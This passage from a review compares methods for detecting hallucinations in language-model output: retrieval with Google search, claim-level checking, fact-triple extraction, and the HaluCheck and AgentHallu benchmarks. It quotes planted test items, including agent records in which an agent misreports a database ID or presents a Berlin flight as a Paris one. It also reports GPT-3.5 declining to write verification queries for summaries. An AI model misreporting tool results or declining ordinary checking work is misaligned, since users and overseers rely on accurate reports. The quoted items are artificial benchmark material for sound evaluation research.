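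Like HaluEval's passages, these profiles are better evidence than a search would normally find, and MiniCheck is not a prompted judge. Hu and colleagues also didn't compare detection on answers written with and without reasoning. In such a comparison, checking against evidence should hold up better than relying on stated certainty, because a profile stays the same however confident the answering model becomes. But a persuasive argument could still mislead a judge that reads it alongside the profile.

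## Evidence from a search engine given to a small model

HaluEval's passages and the scientists' profiles in the previous section were supplied to the model. A working system has to search for its evidence, and it may find the wrong page or none. Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025) tested this in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, using Google search and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics card. Evidence raised accuracy by about three points on average, but the samples were so small that part of this gain could be chance.

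### From a question to five pieces of a web page

The program sends the user's question to Google, opens only the first result and extracts its main text. It cuts the text into pieces of 256 characters, each repeating the last 25 characters of the one before. An embedding model then compares every piece with the question, and the program adds the five closest to the judge's prompt, for a total of at most 1,280 characters of evidence, or roughly 200 words.

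The judge must classify the response as factual or not by answering True or False, with no explanation. Because "sometimes the knowledge may be empty or not useful", the prompt instructs the judge to rely on its own knowledge in those cases. One, five or ten solved examples come before the response to be judged, each with its own space for evidence. If all the spaces are full, a prompt with ten examples holds about 14,000 characters of evidence, of which only the last 1,280 concern the response being judged.

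Ceccarelli and colleagues took 100 answers from each of three datasets, keeping only prompts that ended in a question mark. From FELM, they kept only prompts on world knowledge, science and technology, because a search engine is little help with maths problems. These choices favour retrieval. The datasets also overlap, since FactBench includes parts of FELM and HaluEval.

FELM and FactAlign label answers by different standards, but the judge was given the same instruction for both. In FELM, one wrong sentence makes the whole answer false. In FactAlign, an answer counts as factual if Wikipedia supports at least 75% of its sentences, so a judge that correctly spots one false sentence in eight and calls the answer false would be marked wrong.

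### Small gains on small samples

The table gives accuracy in percent, first without evidence and then with it. The last three rows show SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with five new answers to the same question. In these rows, Llama receives the evidence when it writes the new answers.

| Method | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 1 example | 50 → 54 | 62 → 62 | 62 → 63 | +1.7 |
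| Prompt with 5 examples | 57 → 55 | 53 → 64 | 56 → 59 | +4.0 |
| Prompt with 10 examples | 55 → 59 | 59 → 65 | 59 → 62 | +4.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity of meaning | 59 → 61 | 61 → 60 | 56 → 59 | +1.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, trained contradiction model | 67 → 67 | 64 → 69 | 67 → 71 | +3.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted Llama | 62 → 65 | 57 → 63 | 69 → 68 | +2.7 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons and fell in three. With 100 answers, each score has a standard error of about five points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. The largest, 11 points on FactBench, starts from an unusually low 53%. The overall direction is more convincing, but the 13 gains are not independent because all six methods used the same questions and pages. Ceccarelli and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the evidence made the judge flag more or fewer answers.

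They conclude that more examples work better, but the table only partly supports this. Without evidence, average accuracy was 58.0% with one example, 55.3% with five and 57.7% with ten. With evidence, it was 59.7%, 59.3% and 62.0%. They chose the examples at random and acknowledge that the labels may have been unbalanced. A single example can show only one of the two labels, and if both labels are equally common, at least four of five random examples will share a label 37.5% of the time.

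They also write that SelfCheckGPT consistently beat prompting. That is true of the version with the trained contradiction model, which beat every prompt on every dataset, but not of the other two versions. SelfCheckGPT was designed to rely on a model giving inconsistent answers when it guesses. Here, ChatGPT wrote the FELM answers and Llama wrote the new ones, so the method tested whether a second, smaller model reached the same answer. A useful web page should help with that.

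### Where the evidence gets lost

Ceccarelli and colleagues blame the weak performance partly on reading only the first search result, which is usually popular but may not be informative. Some websites also blocked the program with CAPTCHAs and other bot defences.

Using the question as the search query is another weak point. It works well when the answer is a single fact, because a page that gives the right highway is enough to show that a different one is wrong. But a long answer makes claims that the question doesn't mention. If a user asks who founded a company and the answer adds a wrong year and city, the first page may cover only the founder. Even if the page gives the year, the program ranks pieces by their closeness to the question, so the sentence with the year may not reach the top five.

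Short pieces also lose context. If the program cut the first section's passage about Zilpo Road after its opening clause, drivers in the next piece would reach "it" from U.S. Highway 60, and the 25 characters repeated from the previous piece would not include the road's name.

When the search returns no page, the outcome depends on the prompt. Llama's prompt told it to fall back on its own knowledge. Without such an instruction, a system may treat a failed search as proof that a claim is false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check whether cited papers exist, describes this error and compares several rules for flagging citations, using the same results from three databases. Flagging a citation when any one database had no match produced about 15 times as many false alarms as a rule that looked for agreement among the databases. However, the agreement rule missed citations that gave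 a real paper's title with the wrong details, such as the wrong venue.

### A search for each claim

Other systems split a text into claims and search for each one. The method in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) retrieves five web pages per claim, divides them into four-sentence pieces, and keeps the piece that a ranking model rates highest. This addresses both the narrow query and the short fragments but requires many more searches. The method's checker can report only a conflict or no conflict, so an invented claim passes if the search finds nothing relevant.

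Zhang and colleagues had already tried a more elaborate version, KnowHalu, in 2024. In its first step, which uses no search, a model tries to extract the specific information requested from the answer. If the question is about the main language of Barcelona and the answer is "European languages", there is nothing specific to extract, and KnowHalu flags the answer.

KnowHalu checks the remaining answers step by step. Suppose the question is who wrote the music for the 1977 space film with Luke Skywalker, and the answer is Joy Williams. The first query is used to identify the film, *Star Wars*, and the next to find its composer. A model condenses the Wikipedia passages found for each query, once into ordinary sentences and once into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Luke Skywalker, first appeared in, Star Wars". The judge gives a verdict on the answer based on each form of the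 evidence: correct, incorrect or inconclusive. If the judge has low confidence in the main verdict and high confidence in the other, KnowHalu uses the other.

The next table shows how Starling-7B's score on HaluEval's questions rose as the system added these parts. In all four rows, the system used passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HaluEval's prompt with a single search | 46.65% |
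| Step-by-step queries, evidence as sentences | 62.55% |
| The same, with the check for a specific answer | 69.05% |
| The same, with both forms of evidence combined | 72.30% |

The step-by-step checking accounts for most of the gain of nearly 26 points, although 6.5 points come from a check that needs no evidence. GPT-3.5 also improved, from 53.05% with HaluEval's prompt to 72.05% with the full system. The 15.65-point gain in Zhang and colleagues' abstract matches a less equal comparison, between KnowHalu with HaluEval's own passages (80.70%) and GPT-4 with no evidence (65.05%). When KnowHalu had to find the passages itself, its lead over GPT-4 was 7.25 points.

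Zhang and colleagues also compared specific and general queries. A specific query includes the detail from the answer ("Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?"), while a general query leaves it out ("Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?"). These results are for Starling-7B with evidence given as sentences, and they count an inconclusive verdict as an error.

| Queries | False answers flagged | Correct answers accepted | Accuracy |
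|---|---|---|---|
| Specific only | 66.0% | 64.9% | 65.5% |
| General only | 70.4% | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Both | 68.2% | 69.9% | 69.1% |

A correct detail in the answer helps the search engine find the right page, but a false one can lead to the wrong page. This favours searching for the question, as Ceccarelli and colleagues did, because the question doesn't contain the answer's mistakes. Using both queries worked best. Accuracy rose from 65.2% with one passage per query to 69.1% with two, but using five added less than one further percentage point.

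Splitting can fail before any search. When KnowHalu checked summaries, GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to write queries or responded that none were needed. One summary recommended shaving cream for jellyfish stings, and GPT-3.5 responded that it made no specific claims to check.

### Extracted facts and a supplied document

Osmanaj (2025), in *Open Information Extraction for Fact-Checking Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, tested splitting answers into facts without the uncertainty of a search. GPT-4o turned a biomedical answer and its reference documents into triples, compared the two lists, and marked the facts in the answer that the documents didn't support. The extraction prompt asks for triples that make sense on their own. For example, "This regulatory role extends to other metabolic genes" can't be checked unless the triple names the receptor that plays the role.

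The main test used 731 facts from 60 questions about the thyroid. Of these, 121 were false, with errors written by a language model. Some errors were small, such as a claim that a genetic loss occurs in exactly 30% of certain tumours when the source says about 25%. Osmanaj compared a basic prompt with versions that added detailed instructions, two solved examples or a request for reasoning.

| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
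|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 45.5% | 5.1% | 70.2% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 30.9% | 1.2% | 64.8% |
| Basic, with examples | 38.8% | 7.7% | 65.6% |
| Detailed | 90.9% | 36.7% | 77.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 88.3% | 18.2% | 85.1% |
| Detailed, with examples | 81.0% | 20.5% | 80.2% |
| Detailed, with both | 82.5% | 17.7% | 82.4% |

Detailed instructions doubled recall but produced seven times as many false alarms. Adding reasoning then halved the false alarms and lowered recall by less than three points. Reasoning also lowered GPT-3.5's false positive rate on HaluEval's questions when the passage was in the prompt, so reasoning seems to help when the judge has a source to work from. Examples helped less, and adding them to the best prompt lowered its score. Osmanaj suspects that the two long examples made the prompt unwieldy.

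The counts for the basic prompt with reasoning cover only 577 of the 731 facts, probably because some replies didn't follow the required format, so that row is less reliable than the others. The best prompt also did well on questions about hormones and RNA, with recall of 86.6% and 88.9% and false positive rates of 13.0% and 18.3%. But about half of its flags in the thyroid test were wrong, and its precision would be even lower in a live system with fewer errors to find.

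### Irrelevant, wrong and contradictory evidence

A small model like Llama-3.2-3B may struggle to ignore a useless page, but much stronger models have trouble with this too. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with no evidence, with passages from a simple keyword search, and with evidence human annotators had chosen. On 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, the model got 51 right without evidence, 24 with the search results and 55 with the annotators' evidence. On 55 climate claims from social media, it got 38, 33 and 39 right.

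The fall from 51 to 24 doesn't necessarily mean that the passages misled Claude. The study's prompt templates offer the verdict "not enough information" for insufficient evidence, so a careful judge given irrelevant passages may choose it even if it knows the answer. Claude may have seen some of the answers in training, because fact-checkers had already published verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims. The warning in Ceccarelli and colleagues' prompt, which lets the judge use its own knowledge, could prevent some of this loss.

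In the same study, search results raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 points on the climate claims, which share few words with the scientific abstracts that the search covered.

A page on the right subject can also lead a model to give a verdict that the evidence doesn't justify. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 193 claims about topics in Wikipedia. The model first searched small collections of about 50 relevant passages, then all 20.8 million passages of a Wikipedia copy. Both times, it gave correct verdicts on 101 of the 128 claims that Wikipedia could settle. On the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", its correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The larger collection contained related pages, and the model labelled 48 of the 65 claims "supported" or "refuted".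 Some of those verdicts may be right, if the annotators overlooked a relevant page.

Letting the model search again brought no clear gain. An agent that chose its own searches needed up to 11 model calls per claim, and it was more accurate than a single search on two datasets and less accurate on the third. More searching can't help when the judge already has the evidence but misjudges it. In the small collections, where evidence was easy to find, 56 of the 62 errors on claims with known evidence occurred even though all of that evidence was in the prompt. In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but its verdict was "supported".

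Wrong evidence is harder to notice than irrelevant evidence. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of financial research agents, the researchers changed figures in the passages that the agents read. A check against the same passages flagged only 35% of the resulting wrong answers, because the passages contained the same wrong figures. With a check against an independent source, the share flagged rose to 77%. Comparing repeated answers did not reveal the problem either, because they agreed with one another as often as before, even though none of the final answers was still correct. SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness in the experiment by Ceccarelli and colleagues, where all five new answers draw on the same web page.

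A judge that reads only the first search result doesn't learn whether other pages contradict it, and its verdict may depend on which page Google ranks higher. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, turned 3,180 claims into questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human reviewers confirmed the conflict for 287, or 9% of the total. The claims came from fact-checking datasets, so conflicts are probably rarer for everyday questions. For the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism, the results included a BBC article and a report from Iran's Mehr News Agency that took opposite sides. Models resolved such conflicts better when they also had information about each source's reliability.

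## Reasoning and web search on the same models: HaluCheck in 2026

HaluEval and FELM compared reasoning with evidence on the same judges, but their evidence came from passages or links that already matched the question. In November 2026, researchers at Beijing Normal University and Tencent repeated the comparison with results from a real search engine. Their paper, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, presents HaluCheck, a collection of more than 42,000 texts and agent records in Chinese and English. Reasoning and search each made five models better at checking facts, and search generally helped more.

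### Three kinds of planted error

The first part, HaluReal, covers real people and things. A language model changed some of the names, dates and places in true passages from Wikipedia and answers from question datasets. In an obvious case, it changed Red Axes, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010, into a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. In a subtle one, it changed the year of a song from 1941 to 1942 and added an invented report in *Variety* magazine.

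HaluFake contains encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist. One describes the lunar ceremonies of the Kingdom of Virell and the ancient sect that presided over them.

HaluAgent consists of records of agents, models that carry out a task over several turns by calling tools such as a database or a flight search. The researchers inserted an error into one turn of an existing record and adjusted the later turns to fit. The error can be in the plan, the tool call or the reading of the tool's result. In one record, the database gives an author's ID as 5, but the agent reports it as 8. The judge has to decide whether the record contains a hallucination and find the turn where it began.

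HaluReal and HaluFake test factuality without a source document, while HaluAgent tests faithfulness to the record. Three large open models wrote the false versions, and the researchers kept an item only if all three rated it highly enough. The Chinese and English items come from separate sources, so neither set is a translation of the other.

The judge's prompt allows three verdicts: hallucination, no hallucination and "uncertain". It includes one solved example of each, so the baseline is again a few-shot prompt.

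### How 14 models scored

An "uncertain" verdict earns half a point. If U is the number of such verdicts:

accuracy = (TP + TN + U/2) / all texts

The table gives the accuracy of eight of the 14 models, in percent.

| Judge | Altered facts, Chinese | Altered facts, English | Agent records, Chinese | Agent records, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.35 | 84.87 | 64.55 | 72.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.62 | 81.53 | 50.60 | 72.12 |
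| GPT-5.4 | 63.08 | 71.33 | 50.45 | 72.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.35 | 65.28 | 50.90 | 70.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.57 | 72.10 | 50.00 | 65.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.50 | 63.50 | 45.55 | 70.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.12 | 61.75 | 50.50 | 70.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.80 | 53.75 | 54.90 | 66.55 |

On altered facts, the two Gemini models were well ahead of the rest, most of which scored between 50% and 70%. The spacing between scores is consistent with about 2,000 items per column, which gives a standard error of about one point. The three best scores on English agent records are therefore effectively tied.

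Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, have appeared since the test. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in October for *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, without asking it for an explanation. Its balanced accuracy was 81.6% on claims that contradict known facts and 82.1% on fabricated claims. Those texts differ from HaluCheck's, so the scores don't show where GPT-6 Sol would rank in the table.

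Locating the wrong words was harder than giving a verdict. For altered facts in English, the F1 for locating them was 42.9% with GPT-5.4 and 73.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On average, the models caught errors intended to be subtle more often than moderate ones. Average recall was 87.5% for obvious changes, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. The invented details added to the sentences may explain this. The *Variety* sentence credits the song's success to its "unique modulation", which sounds odd enough to attract attention even if the judge misses the changed year.

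### What "uncertain" is worth

The researchers consider "uncertain" better than an unsupported wrong verdict, but awarding it half a point gives a judge little reason to choose it. Suppose a judge assigns probability p to a text being hallucinated. Its expected score is p points for flagging the text, 1 − p for passing it and 0.5 for "uncertain". If it picks the verdict it considers more likely, it can expect at least 0.5 points, so it can't gain by abstaining. If "uncertain" earned 0.8 points instead, abstaining would give a higher expected score whenever the judge was less than 80% sure of its verdict. The prompt doesn't mention the points, so the models couldn't take them into account.

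The rule can understate how useful a judge is. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" on 55.6% of the English texts with real subjects, which lowered its accuracy to 65.3%. Without those texts, it was right 84% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, which gave a definite verdict on 99% of the texts, was right on 82% of them. GPT-5 Mini probably left out the hardest texts, so it may not be better at detecting hallucinations than Gemini 3 Flash. But a company might prefer it if its staff could check the uncertain cases, which made up more than half of the texts.

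The distortion is much greater for invented subjects. HaluFake contains no sound texts, so recall and the rate of "uncertain" verdicts are enough to work out how often each judge flagged or accepted an invention. These are the English results, in percent:

| Judge | Recall with half points | Flagged | "Uncertain" | Accepted as sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4 | 6.8 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
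| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.9 | 57.8 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 96.7 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4 | 85.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 94.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest recall in this table, yet it never accepted an invented passage. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9%, but the test contains no sound texts, so a judge can score well by flagging almost everything. Its accuracy of 53.8% on HaluReal, where about half the texts are sound, suggests that Qwen3-8B did this.

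Gemini may have been following the prompt. The solved example for "uncertain" is about a regional novelist, Marcus Halloway, who won the Greater Yorkshire Literary Prize in 1987. Both he and the prize appear to be invented. So the prompt presents "uncertain" as the right response to an unfamiliar name, but the scoring gives that response only half a point.

"Uncertain" is also a sensible verdict on the Kingdom of Virell for a judge without a search engine. Failing to recall something is strong evidence that it doesn't exist if it is supposed to be a large country, but weak evidence if it is supposed to be a village or a minor prize. Either a flag or an "uncertain" verdict can keep the passage from being accepted as sound, which is what the user needs.

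### Thinking, then searching

HaluCheck tested thinking and search on five Qwen3 models, from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B. Users can turn Qwen3's thinking mode on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without thinking.

On HaluReal, thinking made the models better at locating the wrong words and correcting them. For example, a passage about the streaming service Samsung TV Plus mentions "its integration with the webOS operating system", where the original passage had Tizen. The model missed the change without thinking, but with thinking it wrote that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung's televisions run Tizen.

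The model already had both facts in memory. The sentence is easy to miss because webOS is a television system, and the model can give a quick verdict on a whole passage without considering whose system it is. When it reasons about Samsung's operating system, it can recall the answer. Reasoning would not help with the catalogue number of a 1945 record, which HaluCheck also altered, unless the model had memorised it.

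In a second case, thinking removed a false alarm about a passage that correctly named the director of a 2014 crime film with Tom Hardy and James Gandolfini. The paper's table of cases includes only verdicts that thinking corrected, so it doesn't show how often thinking made a correct verdict wrong.

Thinking also raised recall on HaluFake and made "uncertain" verdicts rarer, but these changes are weaker evidence of improvement. Every HaluFake text is false, so a judge gains half a point each time it changes "uncertain" to a flag, even if it knows no more about the subject. Reasoning also made judges overconfident in Apple's experiment. A judge that flagged unfamiliar names more readily would raise more false alarms about real but obscure people.

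For the search test, the researchers added results from a commercial search service to the end of the same prompt. Search improved detection, location and correction and made "uncertain" verdicts less common. The gains were generally larger than those from thinking, which can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Weaker models gained the most from search, but they could still trail the best models working without it. On altered facts, the Qwen3 models in the first table started more than 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with a relevant page, a weak model may fail to connect it to the one wrong word in a long passage. The search experiment covered only Qwen3, so it doesn't show how much Gemini would gain.

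DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found a much larger gap between the gains from reasoning and from search. They had 15 models rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-level scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Where reasoning models beat ordinary ones, the average gain in macro-F1 was only 0.06. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35.

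Much of that gain probably came from finding the published verdict. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search included a link to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. No such article exists for a chatbot's new answer, so search would usually help less with detecting hallucinations. The test of reasoning was also less direct than HaluCheck's, because it compared OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o, a different model.

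Having a search tool didn't always help either. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web address in only 14 of its answers. HaluCheck avoided this problem by putting the search results directly into the prompt.

### Agent records already contain most of the evidence

One of the solved examples in HaluCheck's agent prompt shows why web search helps little on agent tasks. A user asks for a flight from London to Paris on May 20. The agent searches for flights from London to Berlin, finds BA8472 for $280 and presents it as a flight to Paris. The judge can find the error just by comparing the user's request with the agent's flight search, and no website would contain that request.

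The search test doesn't appear to have covered agent records. The agent prompt, unlike the prompt for texts, has no place for search results. It requires the judge to assess the agent's tool use by relying on the supplied tool definitions rather than its own knowledge.

Search could still help if an agent makes a claim beyond its tools' output. In another solved example, a database finds no match for a paper, but the agent says the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024. A search might show whether the paper exists. The prompt gives "uncertain" as the correct verdict, which is surprising for a test of faithfulness because the record doesn't support the agent's claim. In *ToolHACE*, the claim would probably count as an unsupported addition.

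The task was hard even with the evidence in the prompt. On Chinese records, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45% and 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Tencent's own HY3-Preview never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50.00%, the score a judge would get by flagging every record in a balanced test.

Too many false alarms seem to be the main problem. The models caught about 80% of the planted errors on average, but their average accuracy across both languages was only 59%. If half the records are sound, the false positive rate must have been about 60%:

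0.80 + 1 − 2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.6

Planning errors were the hardest to catch, with a recall of 73.3%, compared with 82.4% for tool-call errors and 83.9% for misread results. This is understandable, because a plan can be unwise without contradicting anything in the record.

The clearest figures on how thinking affects hallucination detection in agent records come from *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its 693 records come from agents that had not been told to make mistakes. Human annotators compared each final answer with the known correct one and traced wrong answers back to the step responsible. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 for the verdict from 51.8% to 58.6%, but the model's success at finding the responsible step rose only from 21.2% to 23.5%.

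Giving the judge one step at a time helped much more with finding the error. The judge decides after each step whether a hallucination has occurred and stops at the first one it finds. The table compares this method with a prompt that contains the whole record.

| Judge | Macro-F1 for the verdict | Responsible step found | Tokens per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2% → 68.5% | 32.7% → 42.7% | 7,426 → 25,454 |
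| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1% → 51.1% | 19.0% → 35.9% | 6,494 → 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8% → 52.2% | 21.2% → 31.2% | 5,017 → 15,630 |

The verdicts hardly changed, but the cost rose to about 2 to 3.5 times as much. The method is worth paying for when a developer needs to know what went wrong, but not when the system will discard every flagged record anyway.

### Fine-tuning as a yardstick

HaluCheck tested how much training could add by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples from each of three training sets, covering Chinese texts, English texts and English agent records. Half of the examples in each set contained planted errors. Both models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors on HaluCheck's test, which shared no items with the training data.

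On data from other sources, fine-tuning improved the models' results on Chinese texts but worsened them on English texts and agent records. The English test used questions from HaluEval with new false answers written by a language model, so the gains did not carry over even to another set of artificial errors. The models may have learned to recognize the kinds of errors in HaluCheck, such as a swapped name in an encyclopedia passage, more than to check facts in general. *ToolHACE* found a similar dependence on the training data.

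Search results don't tie a judge to one type of error in this way, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors gives researchers exact labels, because they know which words they changed, but it also produces texts that few models would write. At HaluCheck's highest setting, the instructions called for changing 60% of the names and other entities selected from a passage. A judge can notice that something is wrong with such a text without checking most of its claims.

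HaluCheck also covers a narrow range of errors. Its factual texts are mostly encyclopedia passages and short answers. In the real conversations collected by Ren and colleagues, maths and number problems were the worst category, with hallucinations in 60% of answers. Swapping names in Wikipedia passages doesn't test how well a judge would catch errors of that kind.

Some of the changes to agent records are not clearly errors. In one example, the agent has to find a science-fiction film with a certain actor. The altered plan adds that it should check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian, but the agent then searches for the actor's films. A judge could reasonably let that pass. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they accepted 92% of the changes in English agent records and 84% of those in Chinese ones, compared with about 98% in texts. Faulty changes alone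 can't explain the Chinese scores, because a perfect judge would still score about 92% even if the other 16% of changes introduced no errors.

The researchers also tested whether models that do well on HaluCheck do well on natural errors. For texts, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English across the 14 models. HaluCheck's ranking of judges for factual texts is therefore probably a fair guide to how they rank on natural errors, though the natural test contained only 400 texts.

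For agent records, the correlation was only 0.17. The paper describes the agreement on agents as strong, which is true for some other measures, including recall (0.87). But a judge that flags almost everything will have high recall on both tests, so agreement on recall may reflect how often judges flag rather than how well they detect hallucinations.

Testing on natural rather than planted errors can also change which types look hard to detect. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions of known facts when GPT-4o had planted the errors. On natural errors by ChatGPT and Llama, there was no consistent gap between the two error types.

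Tool use shows a similar contrast. HaluCheck's judges caught 82.4% of the planted tool-call errors and found the right turn for 51.4% of those, or about 42% of the total. In *AgentHallu*, five leading commercial models found the responsible step for only 11.6% of natural tool-use errors on average. Part of the gap arises because *AgentHallu* excluded records on which four models gave identical verdicts and blamed the same step. But natural errors also include calls that the agent should have made and didn't. A missing call leaves no wrong word in the record for the judge to find, unlike a planted error of the London-to-Berlin kind.
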